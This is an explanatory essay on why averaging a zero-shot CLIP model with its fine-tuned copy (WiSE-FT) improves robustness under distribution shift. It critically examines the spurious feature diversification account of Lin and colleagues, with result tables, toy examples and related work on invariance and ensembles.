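# Spurious feature diversification as an explanation of why weight averaging is robust

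## Averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned copy

Weight averaging combines two neural networks into one by setting each parameter to a weighted mean of the matching parameters in the originals. Researchers use it largely to handle distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. For example, a classifier trained on photographs may have to label sketches, or photographs from another country.

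Here, one of the two networks is a large pretrained model and the other is a copy of it after further training on some task. Their average often classifies shifted data (data from the changed source) better than either network does, and for some time nobody had a good explanation. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, proposes that the average draws on more of the unreliable cues the two models have learned, so no single cue decides the prediction when the data change.

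### The two models

The pretrained model is OpenAI's CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training adjusts both encoders, in batches of 32,768 pairs, so that the two vectors of a true pair point in nearly the same direction and those of a mismatched pair point in different directions.

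That procedure doesn't use a fixed list of classes, yet the resulting model can sort images into any classes someone can name. To classify an image, one writes a caption for each class (the default template is "A photo of a {label}."), runs the captions through the text encoder, and picks the class whose caption vector best matches the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no labelled examples from the task. The best version of CLIP correctly classified 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

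The caption vectors, stacked side by side, form the weight matrix of a linear classifier on top of the image encoder. Zero-shot CLIP is therefore a complete classifier, with parameters θ₀, before any training on the task. Most pretrained networks can't classify for a new task without such training, so they provide no zero-shot classifier to average with the fine-tuned one.

Fine-tuning continues training from θ₀ on labelled images from the task, which moves the parameters to a new point θ₁. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet's training set, updating every layer in most experiments. This raises accuracy on ImageNet but tends to lower it on shifted data, and ImageNet accuracy does little to predict the drop. Two models they trained with learning rates a factor of ten apart differed by 0.3 percentage points on ImageNet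 and by as much as 8 points on shifted data.

Their remedy, which they named WiSE-FT, is one line of arithmetic:

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ₁

The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0 (the zero-shot model) to 1 (the fine-tuned model). Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 for those without particular knowledge of the task. Weight averaging produces a single network of the original size, so running it takes no more compute than running either original model, and trying another α requires no retraining. Output averaging, an older technique, takes twice the compute because it runs both models and averages their scores. The two methods give identical predictions if fine-tuning changes only the final linear layer, but their predictions differ after end-to-end fine-tuning.

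### Why the average is a working network at all

Averaging the weights works badly for most pairs of networks. For example, a network with two parameters, a and b, and output b · a · x returns x at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but at their mean, (0, 0), it returns zero for every input. Large networks have many such pairs of very different settings, which compute nearly the same function even though the points between them need not compute anything useful. Wortsman and colleagues note that interpolating between two networks with separate random starting points gives accuracy no better than chance.

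Averaging works in WiSE-FT because θ₁ was fine-tuned from θ₀. To test whether two networks can be averaged, researchers evaluate the model at many points along the straight line between their parameters and look for a barrier, a stretch where the loss (the error that training minimises) jumps. If there is no barrier, the pair has linear mode connectivity, a term that Frankle and colleagues coined in 2020, according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) tested image networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights, on tasks ranging from clip art to chest X-rays, and found no barrier. The fine-tuned networks were also close together. On clip art, the distance between two of them was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from random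 weights.

The two runs have to share some training as well as a starting point. Neyshabur and colleagues found barriers between networks trained from the same random weights. Frankle's group had found that runs of large vision networks with their first epochs in common ended up in one linearly connected region, as *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) recounts. Pretraining provides this shared training, but on language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model can still settle in a small set of separate regions.

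Wortsman and colleagues extended the idea slightly by using the pretrained model itself as one end of the line. On ImageNet and all five shifted test sets below, accuracy at every point on the line was at least the corresponding weighted average of the two endpoint accuracies. This connectivity explains why the averaged model's accuracy does not collapse, but not why it should be higher than that of both endpoints.

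### Scores on shifted data

Five test sets supply the shifted data, each with classes that ImageNet also has:

- **ImageNet-V2** is a fresh test set whose makers tried to reproduce the original closely.
- **ImageNet-R** holds renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as sculptures and paintings.
- **ImageNet Sketch** has sketches in place of photographs.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap ImageNet's.
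- **ImageNet-A** collects natural images from 200 classes that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

The main results are for CLIP ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models, fine-tuned end to end and averaged with α = 0.5. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
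| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| Mean of the five variants | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

These results date from 2022, when the paper was published, and the model is now old. They still matter here because Lin and colleagues used them unchanged as the baseline for their own method.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet but lowered it by about 4 points on average across the variants. It helped by 9 points on ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet, but reduced accuracy by 12 points on ImageNet-R and 13 on ImageNet-A. The weight-averaged model beats both original models in every row. It scores 63.0% on the variants, whereas picking one of the two original models at random for each image would be expected to score about 56%. This result does not depend on a lucky choice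 of α. Wortsman and colleagues tried values in steps of 0.05, and every setting from 0.50 to 0.80 beat both original models on ImageNet and on the mean of the variants.

Results on other datasets are a bit more mixed. On a wildlife-camera dataset with pictures from new locations, zero-shot CLIP performs very poorly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 15.5 out of 100. The fine-tuned model scored 39.9, and an equal average of the two scored 46.1. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the zero-shot model contributes robustness simply by being the better classifier on shifted data. On YTBB-Robust, a test built from video frames, the equal average reached 89.7%, well above the fine-tuned model's 66.5% but well below the zero-shot model's 95.8%, in an experiment that fine-tuned only the last layer. It is therefore common, but not guaranteed, for the average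 at α = 0.5 to beat both original models.

Wortsman and colleagues had a partial explanation. They studied models that differed only in the last layer and found that the fine-tuned model had a larger gap between its top two scores on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had a larger gap on shifted data. When the two models disagree, the average therefore tends to match the prediction of the model better suited to the data. This explanation is sensible, but it covers only images that at least one of the two models gets right, and the average also gets some right that both models get wrong. Lin and colleagues started from those images, and their explanation is based on the kinds of features the two models use.

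### Invariant and spurious features

An invariant feature of the input indicates the label in both training data and shifted data, while a spurious feature indicates it in training data but may stop doing so under shift. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual example. Most photographs of cows are taken in green pastures, and most photographs of camels in deserts. A network can get a very low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will fail on a cow on a beach. Here the animal's shape is the invariant feature and the landscape is the spurious one.

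The received view is that a robust model should rely on invariant features and discard the spurious ones. Arjovsky and colleagues gave it a precise form. They suppose that the training data come in separate environments, such as different countries or different photographers, and they judge a predictor f by its worst case:

R(f) = max over environments e of Rᵉ(f)

where Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e, and the maximum runs over every environment that could arise, including ones absent from training.

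Their small regression problem shows how strict this standard is. A quantity X₁ causes Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂. Ordinary least squares gives X₁ a coefficient of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + 1). In training environments with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, the coefficient on X₂ is about 0.91 and 0.95, so the prediction relies mostly on the effect of Y rather than its cause. These coefficients are right for those environments, but in a new environment something else may set X₂, perhaps to a million, and then the prediction is absurd. The worst-case error stays finite only if the coefficient is 1 on X₁ and exactly 0 on X₂.

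Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to find such rules from data. It searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's pictures and 90% of another's, the optimal classifier weights a green background differently in each country, so a representation that includes the background doesn't meet this condition. The practical version adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as a fixed classifier gets further from optimal in any environment.

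Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) disappointed on real datasets, partly because it requires knowing which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that most datasets are not in a form that allows this, in part because researchers commonly shuffle examples together. According to *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), the original paper's main guarantee covers only linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed classification under a fairly natural model of the data and found that, even in the linear case, the optimal IRM solution misses the best invariant predictor more often than it finds it. They concluded that IRM offers no fundamental improvement on ordinary training in their setting. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in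 *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance on very simple problems modelled on IRM's own motivating examples, and can do worse than ordinary training on new environments. The practical version is also extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

These are mathematical results about small models, so they make the method's poor performance on real images unsurprising but don't quite prove what caused it. Lin and colleagues cite a benchmark comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz as evidence of the poor performance. They add other possible causes: the strong regularization the method needs, the difficulty of the optimization, and the large number of parameters in modern networks, which lets them fit the training data in too many ways.

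Weight averaging has repeatedly improved scores on shifted data, even though it is not designed to separate invariant features from spurious ones. Lin and colleagues attribute this to spurious feature diversification. A model that relies on many different spurious features, each with a small effect on the prediction, does better under shift than one that relies on a few, because many features seldom push the prediction toward the same wrong answer at once. Averaging two models that have learned different spurious features produces a model of the first kind.

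The idea that using more spurious features can make a model more robust contradicts the usual view, which holds that spurious features should get zero weight and that each additional one is a liability. The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Arjovsky and colleagues consider the worst environment that could arise. Diversification offers no protection there, because one can always imagine a world in which every spurious feature misleads at once, and Lin and colleagues accept that an average of ordinarily trained models may fail in such a world. Lin and colleagues instead measure accuracy averaged over random shifts, in which each spurious feature's correlation with the label breaks or holds independently of the others.

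## Images that both models get wrong and their average gets right

Lin and colleagues found that on many shifted images, the zero-shot and fine-tuned models are both wrong but their weight average is right. They call these FalseFalseTrue cases, and a good part of WiSE-FT's gain comes from them. This part of the gain can't be explained by one model correcting the other's mistakes, which is the simplest account of why the average beats both models, because neither model classifies these images correctly.

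These images are hard to explain if averaging works by picking the better model for each image, because even a perfect choice between the two models would get every one of them wrong.

### A brown dog on grass

Lin and colleagues explain these cases with a small example in which a classifier has to distinguish dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. The animal's shape is the invariant feature, and background and fur are spurious features.

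Suppose one model has learned to use shape and background, and another has learned to use shape and fur. Both classify every training photograph correctly. Now they meet a dog with brown fur standing on grass, and produce these logits (raw class scores):

| | Dog | Cow | Camel | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | Cow |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | Camel |
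| Mean of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Dog |

The first model gets the image wrong because of the grass, and the second because of the brown fur. Averaging leaves the support for "dog" at 0.4 because both models base it on the animal's shape. Each misleading cue affects only one model, so averaging halves its effect from 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than the support for "dog".

The example works only when the misleading cues are moderately strong. Let shape add s to the score for "dog", and let each misleading cue add c to the score of a wrong class. Each model is wrong when c is greater than s, and the mean is right when c/2 is less than s, so a FalseFalseTrue case occurs only when c is between s and 2s. Here c is 0.6, which is between 0.4 and 0.8. If each cue added 1.0 instead, the mean would be [0.4, 0.5, 0.5], which is still wrong. The two cues must also favor different wrong classes. Both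 models give a brown dog on sand the scores [0.4, 0, 0.6], so their mean is the same and also wrong.

This example averages the two models' scores, so strictly it shows output averaging rather than weight averaging. Lin and colleagues treat the two as similar here and discuss the difference later. They also let both models use the same invariant feature, which simplifies the example, but their theory doesn't require it.

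### Counting the cases

Lin and colleagues measured how common such images are in ImageNet and its five shifted variants. For each image, they recorded whether the zero-shot model, the fine-tuned model and their weight average classified it correctly. This gives eight groups of images, one for each combination of right and wrong answers.

They then asked how much a set of images G contributes to the average's overall gain, using this measure:

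contribution(G) = [correct(G, average) − max{correct(G, zero-shot), correct(G, fine-tuned)}] / N

where correct(G, model) is the number of images in G that the model classifies correctly, and N is the size of the whole dataset. For example, take a dataset of 1,000 images and a group of 200 of them. If the two original models classify 120 and 118 of the group correctly and the average classifies 130, the average is 10 images ahead of the better model, and the group contributes 10/1,000, or one percentage point.

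They applied the measure to two sets of images. One set, call it the split images, holds those that exactly one of the two original models gets right. The matched images are the rest, which both models get right or both get wrong. On matched images the two models have the same number correct by definition, so the formula reduces to

(both wrong, average right − both right, average wrong) / N

The first term is the share of FalseFalseTrue cases, and the second is the share of images that both models get right and their average gets wrong. The second term was about 0.5% on every dataset. The paper's main text defines the FalseFalseTrue ratio as the number of FalseFalseTrue cases divided by the size of the dataset, but according to an appendix, the plotted values are the first term minus the second. The actual share of FalseFalseTrue cases is therefore about half a percentage point higher than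 plotted.

Lin and colleagues do this subtraction because neural networks are nonlinear. Averaging two models' weights doesn't exactly average their scores, and the discrepancy will make some wrong predictions right by luck. They assume it makes about as many right predictions wrong, which they can count, and use that count to estimate the number of lucky corrections.

It is a rough correction. When two models both classify an image correctly, the true class often has a comfortable lead, and a small disturbance seldom overturns it. When both are wrong, the top scores may be closer together and easier to reorder, but with a thousand classes, a random reordering could put many other wrong classes first. These two effects work in opposite directions and may not cancel. Averaging the two models' outputs would give a cleaner comparison, because the mean of their scores contains no such disturbance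 and any FalseFalseTrue case would come from the scores alone.

### Results by dataset

The net contribution of the matched images was positive on all six datasets, including ordinary ImageNet. FalseFalseTrue cases outnumbered cases where both models were right and their average was wrong, and the margin was largest on the shifted datasets. More surprisingly, the contribution of the split images was negative on some datasets, meaning that the average did worse on them than the better original model did.

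The paper is inconsistent about which datasets these were. One appendix gives ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch as examples, and another gives ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The second pair is more likely to be correct. The two models tie on all but the split images, so the model that is better overall is also better on the split images. The contributions of the matched and split images therefore add up exactly to the average's gain over the better model. The matched images can contribute more than the whole gain only if the split images' contribution is negative, which the main text reports for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

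The published accuracies also support this and bound the size of the effect. The table below is calculated from them, assuming that the counts come from equivalent models and that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are the only exceptions among the shifted sets. All figures are in percentage points.

| Test set | Better original model, and its lead | Gain of average over it | Net contribution of matched images |
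|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Fine-tuned, 9.0 | 1.9 | At most 1.9 |
| ImageNet-R | Zero-shot, 12.0 | 1.1 | More than 1.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Zero-shot, 1.9 | 5.7 | At most 5.7 |
| ObjectNet | Zero-shot, 3.4 | 4.3 | At most 4.3 |
| ImageNet-A | Zero-shot, 13.1 | 2.4 | More than 2.4 |

On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the fine-tuned model is far worse than the zero-shot model, so when only one of them is right, it is usually the zero-shot model. The average should therefore have kept nearly all of the zero-shot model's correct answers, but it lost more of them than it gained from the fine-tuned model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence, which lets it dominate the average even when it is wrong. On ImageNet Sketch, the two models are almost equally accurate, so following the wrong one could do much less harm.

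The FalseFalseTrue cases are therefore quite important on those two datasets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 images, so the average's gain of 1.1 points is about 330 images, and the matched images contributed more than that. Without the gain from the matched images, the average would have scored below the zero-shot model. On the other three shifted datasets, the split images caused no net loss and may have contributed much of the gain.

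Ordinary corrections are more common than the measure suggests. Across the five shifted sets, the average and the zero-shot model were right and the fine-tuned model was wrong on 10.6% of all images. Most of these don't count as a contribution because the measure credits the average only for beating the better model, and on four of the five sets that is the zero-shot model, which already had them right. Nothing offsets the FalseFalseTrue cases except the half-point of accidents.

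### Do the two models use different features?

The animal example assumes that the two models rely on different features. As evidence, Lin and colleagues present heat maps made with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016. It colours an image by how strongly each region raises the score of a chosen class. The maps highlight different regions for the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, and Lin and colleagues interpret the maps for the weight average as showing a more diverse set of features. They write that this confirms the assumption.

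A heat map can't confirm the theory, because it shows where in the image the evidence lies but not what the evidence is. In the animal example, the dog's shape and its brown fur occupy the same pixels, so a map that lit up the dog couldn't show which of the two the model was using. The map could help somewhat by separating the dog from the grass. But a bright patch on the animal might reflect an invariant feature, a spurious one or a mixture, and the theory depends on which it is. Two models could also use different parts of a dog, such as the head and the legs, and both be relying on good evidence.

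The maps are also only illustrations, with no measure of how far the two models' regions overlap across a whole dataset, or on FalseFalseTrue images in particular. A model halfway between two others would be expected to respond to regions that matter to each of them, and it might well do so even on images it gets wrong. Elsewhere in the paper, when they need to know how many features two real models share, Lin and colleagues concede that with real data they can't easily tell which kind of feature a model depends on, or how heavily. The same limit seems to apply to the heat maps.

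Work by Allen-Zhu and Li also supports the idea that separately trained models can rely on different features. They found that networks with the same architecture and training data can learn different features when they start from different random weights, and they proved a version of this for two-layer networks. This makes the general idea plausible, but WiSE-FT's fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model's weights and may keep much of what that model had learned. Still, the zero-shot model was trained on captioned pictures from the internet and fine-tuning uses ImageNet's labelled photographs, which is a reason to expect some difference in the features the two models rely on.

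### Other routes to the same pattern

Suppose we grant the counts in full. How much do they tell us about spurious features?

Under output averaging, a wrong class that outscores the true class in both models also outscores it in the mean. So in a FalseFalseTrue case, for every wrong class, at least one model must score the true class higher, and by enough to outweigh any lead the wrong class has in the other model. In the example, the first model scores "cow" 0.2 above "dog" and the second scores "dog" 0.4 above "cow", so "dog" has the higher mean score. The two models must therefore give different wrong answers, and the true class can't be far behind the top class in either. This condition on the scores holds regardless of what produced them.

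Misleading backgrounds and fur can produce such scores, but so can classes that look alike. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, many of them similar. One model may label a husky a malamute and the other may label it an Eskimo dog, with "husky" a close second in both. Both models may have relied on the dog's face and coat rather than the snow in the background, and drawn the boundaries between breeds in slightly different places.

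Random error in training could also explain some of these images. The benefit of ensembles on unshifted data is usually explained this way: models trained on limited, noisy samples make partly independent errors, which shrink when averaged. Lin and colleagues exclude this effect from their theory by assuming infinite data, so that any remaining failure must come from the shift. That is a fair way to isolate one mechanism in the theory, but CLIP's training data were finite, so the count of FalseFalseTrue images would include cases of both kinds.

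The result on ordinary ImageNet suggests that both kinds occur. In the formal theory, every spurious feature matches the label on unshifted data and every model is almost perfectly accurate there, so the theory predicts almost no FalseFalseTrue cases. Yet the matched images made a positive net contribution on ImageNet too. A plausible defense of the theory is that real spurious features are unreliable even within ImageNet, whose test set surely includes a few cows on beaches. But then the theory's sharp distinction between shifted and unshifted data doesn't hold for the photographs it is meant to explain.

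The larger counts under shift are better evidence, but they also have an ordinary explanation. FalseFalseTrue cases can occur only on images that both models get wrong, and shift makes such images more common. On ImageNet these cases can't exceed 18.7% of the test set, because the fine-tuned model gets the other 81.3% right. On ObjectNet, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A, the limit is about half. If averaging corrected a fixed fraction of shared errors for reasons unrelated to spurious features, the number corrected would still rise under shift. Lin and colleagues divide by the size of the whole dataset, which is right for measuring a contribution to accuracy. Showing that shift makes averaging more likely to correct a shared error would require dividing by the number of images that both models get wrong.

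### With only two classes

Problems with two classes are a useful check because output averaging can't produce a FalseFalseTrue case in them. When both models are wrong, they must have chosen the same wrong class. If the only options are "dog" and "cow" and both models call a dog a cow, then "cow" has the higher score in both, and so in any weighted mean of the two.

This argument does not cover weight averaging when a network's output is nonlinear in its weights. Suppose a positive output from the earlier tiny network, b · a · x, means "dog". For a dog with x = 1, the settings (a, b) = (3, −1) and (−1, 3) both wrongly give −3, but their mean, (1, 1), correctly gives 1. The network has only one input, so feature diversity cannot explain the correction. A model and its fine-tuned copy are presumably much closer together than these two settings, so such corrections should be rarer. Counting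 them on a two-class task would directly estimate how many FalseFalseTrue cases are luck, and perhaps give a better estimate than the half-point subtraction.

Diversification could still help with two classes. If camels are removed from the problem, leaving dogs and cows, an image might show a black dog on grass. The model that uses background gives [0.4, 0.6] and predicts a cow. The model that uses fur gives [1.0, 0], since black fur goes with dogs, and the mean is [0.7, 0.3], which is right. Averaging has diluted the misleading effect of the grass, as before, but this isn't a FalseFalseTrue case because one model was already right. The number of FalseFalseTrue cases is therefore a poor measure of diversification, which can account for all of the improvement on a dataset that has none of them. A dataset can also have many such cases with no spurious features involved.

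The observation establishes that the two models often make different kinds of mistakes, and that averaging them can therefore correct errors that choosing between them cannot. Any good theory of WiSE-FT has to allow for this. Lin and colleagues built a formal model that predicts such cases, but the cases prompted the theory, so the match is more a check on the theory's consistency than an independent test.

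A sharper test would look at which wrong classes the models chose, since the sorting into eight groups records only whether each model was right. If spurious features are responsible, the model that uses background should call the brown dog on grass a cow, and the model that uses fur should call it a camel. If the cause is confusion between similar breeds, the wrong answers should be similar breeds whatever the background. This test requires a list of which cues went with which class in training, and nobody has one for CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs.

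## Experiments that vary the number of unreliable cues

Nobody has a list of the cues CLIP learned, so Lin and colleagues made a dataset, MultiColorMNIST, with cues they chose themselves. It uses handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection, and follows the rules of their formal model. This is a toy model in which each spurious feature matches the label in training but may switch to a random class on shifted data, independently of the others. Each image contains one digit, whose shape is the invariant feature, and 32 coloured patches, each of which is a separate spurious feature.

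In training images, the label determines the colour of every patch. There are ten classes and ten colours, and each patch has its own mapping from classes to colours. On images of a 5, for example, the first patch is always white and the second is always yellow. In test images, each patch independently takes one of the ten colours at random with probability p, and otherwise keeps the colour that matches the label. The random colour is the right one a tenth of the time, so a patch matches the label with probability 1 − 0.9p, which is 37% at p = 0.7 and 19% at p = 0.9.

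The comparison dataset, SingleColorMNIST, has the same layout, except that all 32 patches in an image share one colour. It therefore has one spurious feature instead of 32, though colour covers the same amount of the image in both datasets.

Lin and colleagues trained two small networks on each dataset and averaged their outputs. Each network had two layers and 64 hidden units and was trained for 5,000 steps. The two networks differed only in their random starting weights. The experiment was repeated with 20 random seeds, and the table shows the mean accuracy on the test images, in percent.

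| p | 32 cues: each network | 32 cues: average | One cue: each network | One cue: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100.0, 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.0, 91.1 | 91.0 |
| 0.3 | 99.9, 99.9 | 100.0 | 72.9, 73.0 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 95.8, 96.1 | 98.1 | 54.9, 55.0 | 54.9 |
| 0.7 | 71.1, 71.8 | 78.6 | 37.4, 37.6 | 37.4 |
| 0.8 | 48.6, 49.3 | 55.3 | 27.9, 28.1 | 27.9 |
| 0.9 | 26.0, 26.6 | 29.3 | 19.3, 19.5 | 19.3 |

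With 32 cues, averaging gained almost 7 points over the better network at p = 0.7, where results varied by only about a point between seeds. With one cue, it gained nothing at any p. The 32-cue gain is small under the mildest and most severe shifts, because each network is already nearly perfect under a mild shift and the patches carry little information under a severe one. A single network also did far better with 32 cues than with one (about 71% against 37% at p = 0.7), so it must already have been using several of them.

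A classifier that used only the colour would score 1 − 0.9p, or 91%, 73%, 55%, 37%, 28% and 19% for the rows of the table. The single-cue networks score within about half a point of this in every row, which Lin and colleagues don't discuss. The networks apparently ignored the digit almost completely, which makes sense, since the colour predicts the training label perfectly and is much easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. The same is probably true when there are 32 perfect colour cues.

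If so, this is a purer test of spurious feature diversification than the toy model, where invariant features always contribute some support for the right class. Here the predictions seem to depend entirely on the patches. The patches can be enough because the dataset breaks their link to the class at random. At p = 0.7, a patch points to the right class 37% of the time and to any particular wrong class only 7% of the time, so the right class tends to win once enough patches contribute to the prediction. The experiment therefore confirms that diversification works when cues fail independently and at random, but it can't show whether cues in photographs fail that way.

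### Larger ensembles

Lin and colleagues also averaged the outputs of up to 16 networks, each from its own random start.

| Networks averaged | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at p = 0.7 (%) | 71.7 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 | 86.8 |
| Accuracy at p = 0.8 (%) | 49.3 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.9 |

On SingleColorMNIST, accuracy at p = 0.8 stayed between 27.7% and 27.9% for every ensemble size.

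At p = 0.8, the first two doublings added more than 6 points each, and the next two added about 1.5 points each, which is roughly the variation between runs. One interpretation is that the first few networks add patches that the others did not use, but because there are only 32 patches, later networks mostly add ones that the ensemble already uses.

A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole reason. Suppose a rule ignores the digit and picks the class that the most patches point to, breaking ties at random. At p = 0.8, it would need seven or eight patches to match one network, and about 13 to match 16 networks. With all 32 patches, it would be right about 90% of the time. The ensemble levelled off at 65%, so it still wasn't using most of the information in the pool.

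The networks may all prefer the same patches, or they may use many patches but give most of them very little weight. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help with either problem, because averaging removes the differences between networks and keeps what they share. The performance of any such ensemble must eventually level off as its output approaches the average output of such networks, even with an unlimited supply of cues.

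### Which patches each network uses

Lin and colleagues measured how much a network relied on each patch by turning one patch black at a time and recording how much the prediction changed. The resulting maps differ between the two networks, and the map for their average covers more patches than either network's map.

The patch test is much better evidence than the heat maps for CLIP, because each patch is a single cue that the experimenters know is spurious. The test also changes the image and measures the effect. If one network responds to a patch and the other doesn't, their averaged output will respond to it about half as strongly, more or less by arithmetic, so the broader map for the average is not really a separate finding. The informative result is that two networks with the same data and architecture came to rely on different patches.

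The dataset would also allow the sharper test that is impossible with CLIP. For an image that both networks get wrong and their average gets right, one could check whether each network's wrong answer is the class indicated by the patches it relies on most. Lin and colleagues report accuracies and maps for these datasets but do not report a count of FalseFalseTrue cases.

The main limitation is that all these experiments average outputs instead of weights, because no suitable pretrained model existed for coloured digits. They therefore support the claim about diverse cues, but the claim that WiSE-FT works the same way still depends on the theory.

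### Do ordinary networks learn different features?

MultiColorMNIST has 32 interchangeable cues by design, so networks unsurprisingly pick different ones. Real images might not contain interchangeable cues. The best-known argument that they do is in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020). Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to explain why averaging the outputs of several networks raises accuracy even on unshifted data, when the networks differ only in their random seeds and each already fits the training set perfectly.

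They answer that real data have a "multi-view" structure, in which several features can each identify a class. One can recognise a car by its headlights, wheels or windows, and most photographs of cars show all of them. Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. Both features of the right class are present in 80% of the images, and one is missing in the other 20%.

The network first learns one feature per class, whichever its random starting weights favour. This is enough to classify 90% of the training images correctly, namely all those with both features and half of the rest. Once the network classifies an image correctly by a wide margin, that image has almost no further effect on training. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature from, so it then memorises them from their noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and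 90% on new ones. Another network may learn the other feature, and an average over enough networks will have both and classify everything correctly.

Allen-Zhu and Li supported this account with experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

- Averaging ten networks of the ResNet-34 type raised accuracy from 71.7% to 76.9%. Training the sum of ten such networks as one large model gave only 68.9%, so the gain comes from training them separately and can't be due to size.
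- A single network trained to imitate the ten-network average reached 73.7%. One network can therefore hold more of the useful features than it learns from the labels alone.
- In another test they fed new networks the output of an intermediate layer of a fixed, pretrained network. When each new network received only an eighth of that layer's channels, the accuracy of one type of network fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, but that of the ensemble barely moved, from 82.6% to 82.2%.

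The last result is good evidence of redundancy, since different slices of the layer must contain different ways of reaching the same answers. Ensembles also did not help on artificial data drawn from Gaussian distributions, even when some of the labels were deliberately wrong. If averaging worked simply by smoothing out random errors in training, it should have helped there too. Allen-Zhu and Li also argue against this explanation by pointing out that networks with different seeds are almost equally accurate, but this argument is weaker, because two networks can have the same accuracy and make their mistakes on different images.

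The multi-view account makes Lin and colleagues' premise more believable, since separately trained networks do seem to learn different subsets of the available features. But the features in that account are headlights and wheels, which are good evidence for a car anywhere. They fail when they are missing from a photograph, whereas a spurious feature fails by pointing to the wrong class. Averaging helps in both situations, because a second network can detect wheels that the first misses or outweigh the first's error when grass misleads it. If the zero-shot and fine-tuned models differ mainly in which good features they learned, their average would still do better on shifted data, but spurious features would explain little of the improvement.

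### Training networks to be diverse

If diverse features make weight averages robust, training for diversity should make them even more robust. Several groups have tried this, with mixed results.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examines two leading methods, DivDis and D-BAT. Both train several classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on a second, unlabelled set of images, in the hope that one has learned the right feature. Someone must then choose that classifier. Benoit and colleagues assumed a perfect choice, so their scores are for the best classifier in each group.

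Even so, the methods' accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the unlabelled images had the wrong mix of cues, and the best mix depended on the method. D-BAT did best when the spurious cue always contradicted the true label in those images, and DivDis did best when the two were unrelated. Using the second-best pretrained network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

Adding classifiers didn't help either. On a task of telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the background matches the bird in every training image, D-BAT's accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 57.1% with two, three, four or five classifiers. Benoit and colleagues also proved that, for a two-class test set of n images, there are sets of 2n − 1 classifiers in which any two agree on at most half the images and none does better than chance. Flexible networks can easily disagree,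 since there are vastly more wrong ways to label new images than right ones.

The findings of Benoit and colleagues don't refute Lin and colleagues, though they seem to contradict the ensemble results on MultiColorMNIST, where going from two networks to four added 6 points. Benoit and colleagues pick the best classifier, so an additional one helps only if it beats all the others. An ensemble averages the outputs, so an additional network can help even if it is no better than the rest, provided it makes different mistakes. The findings do show that disagreement between models is a poor goal in itself, and that much depends on what the network tends to learn by default.

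In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* (2026), Leng, Chen and colleagues present DOREEN, a method for diversifying the features themselves. They train two or more networks together, with a penalty for learning similar features, and join the features into one list. They then train a simple classifier on that list, either in the ordinary way or with a method designed to find invariant features.

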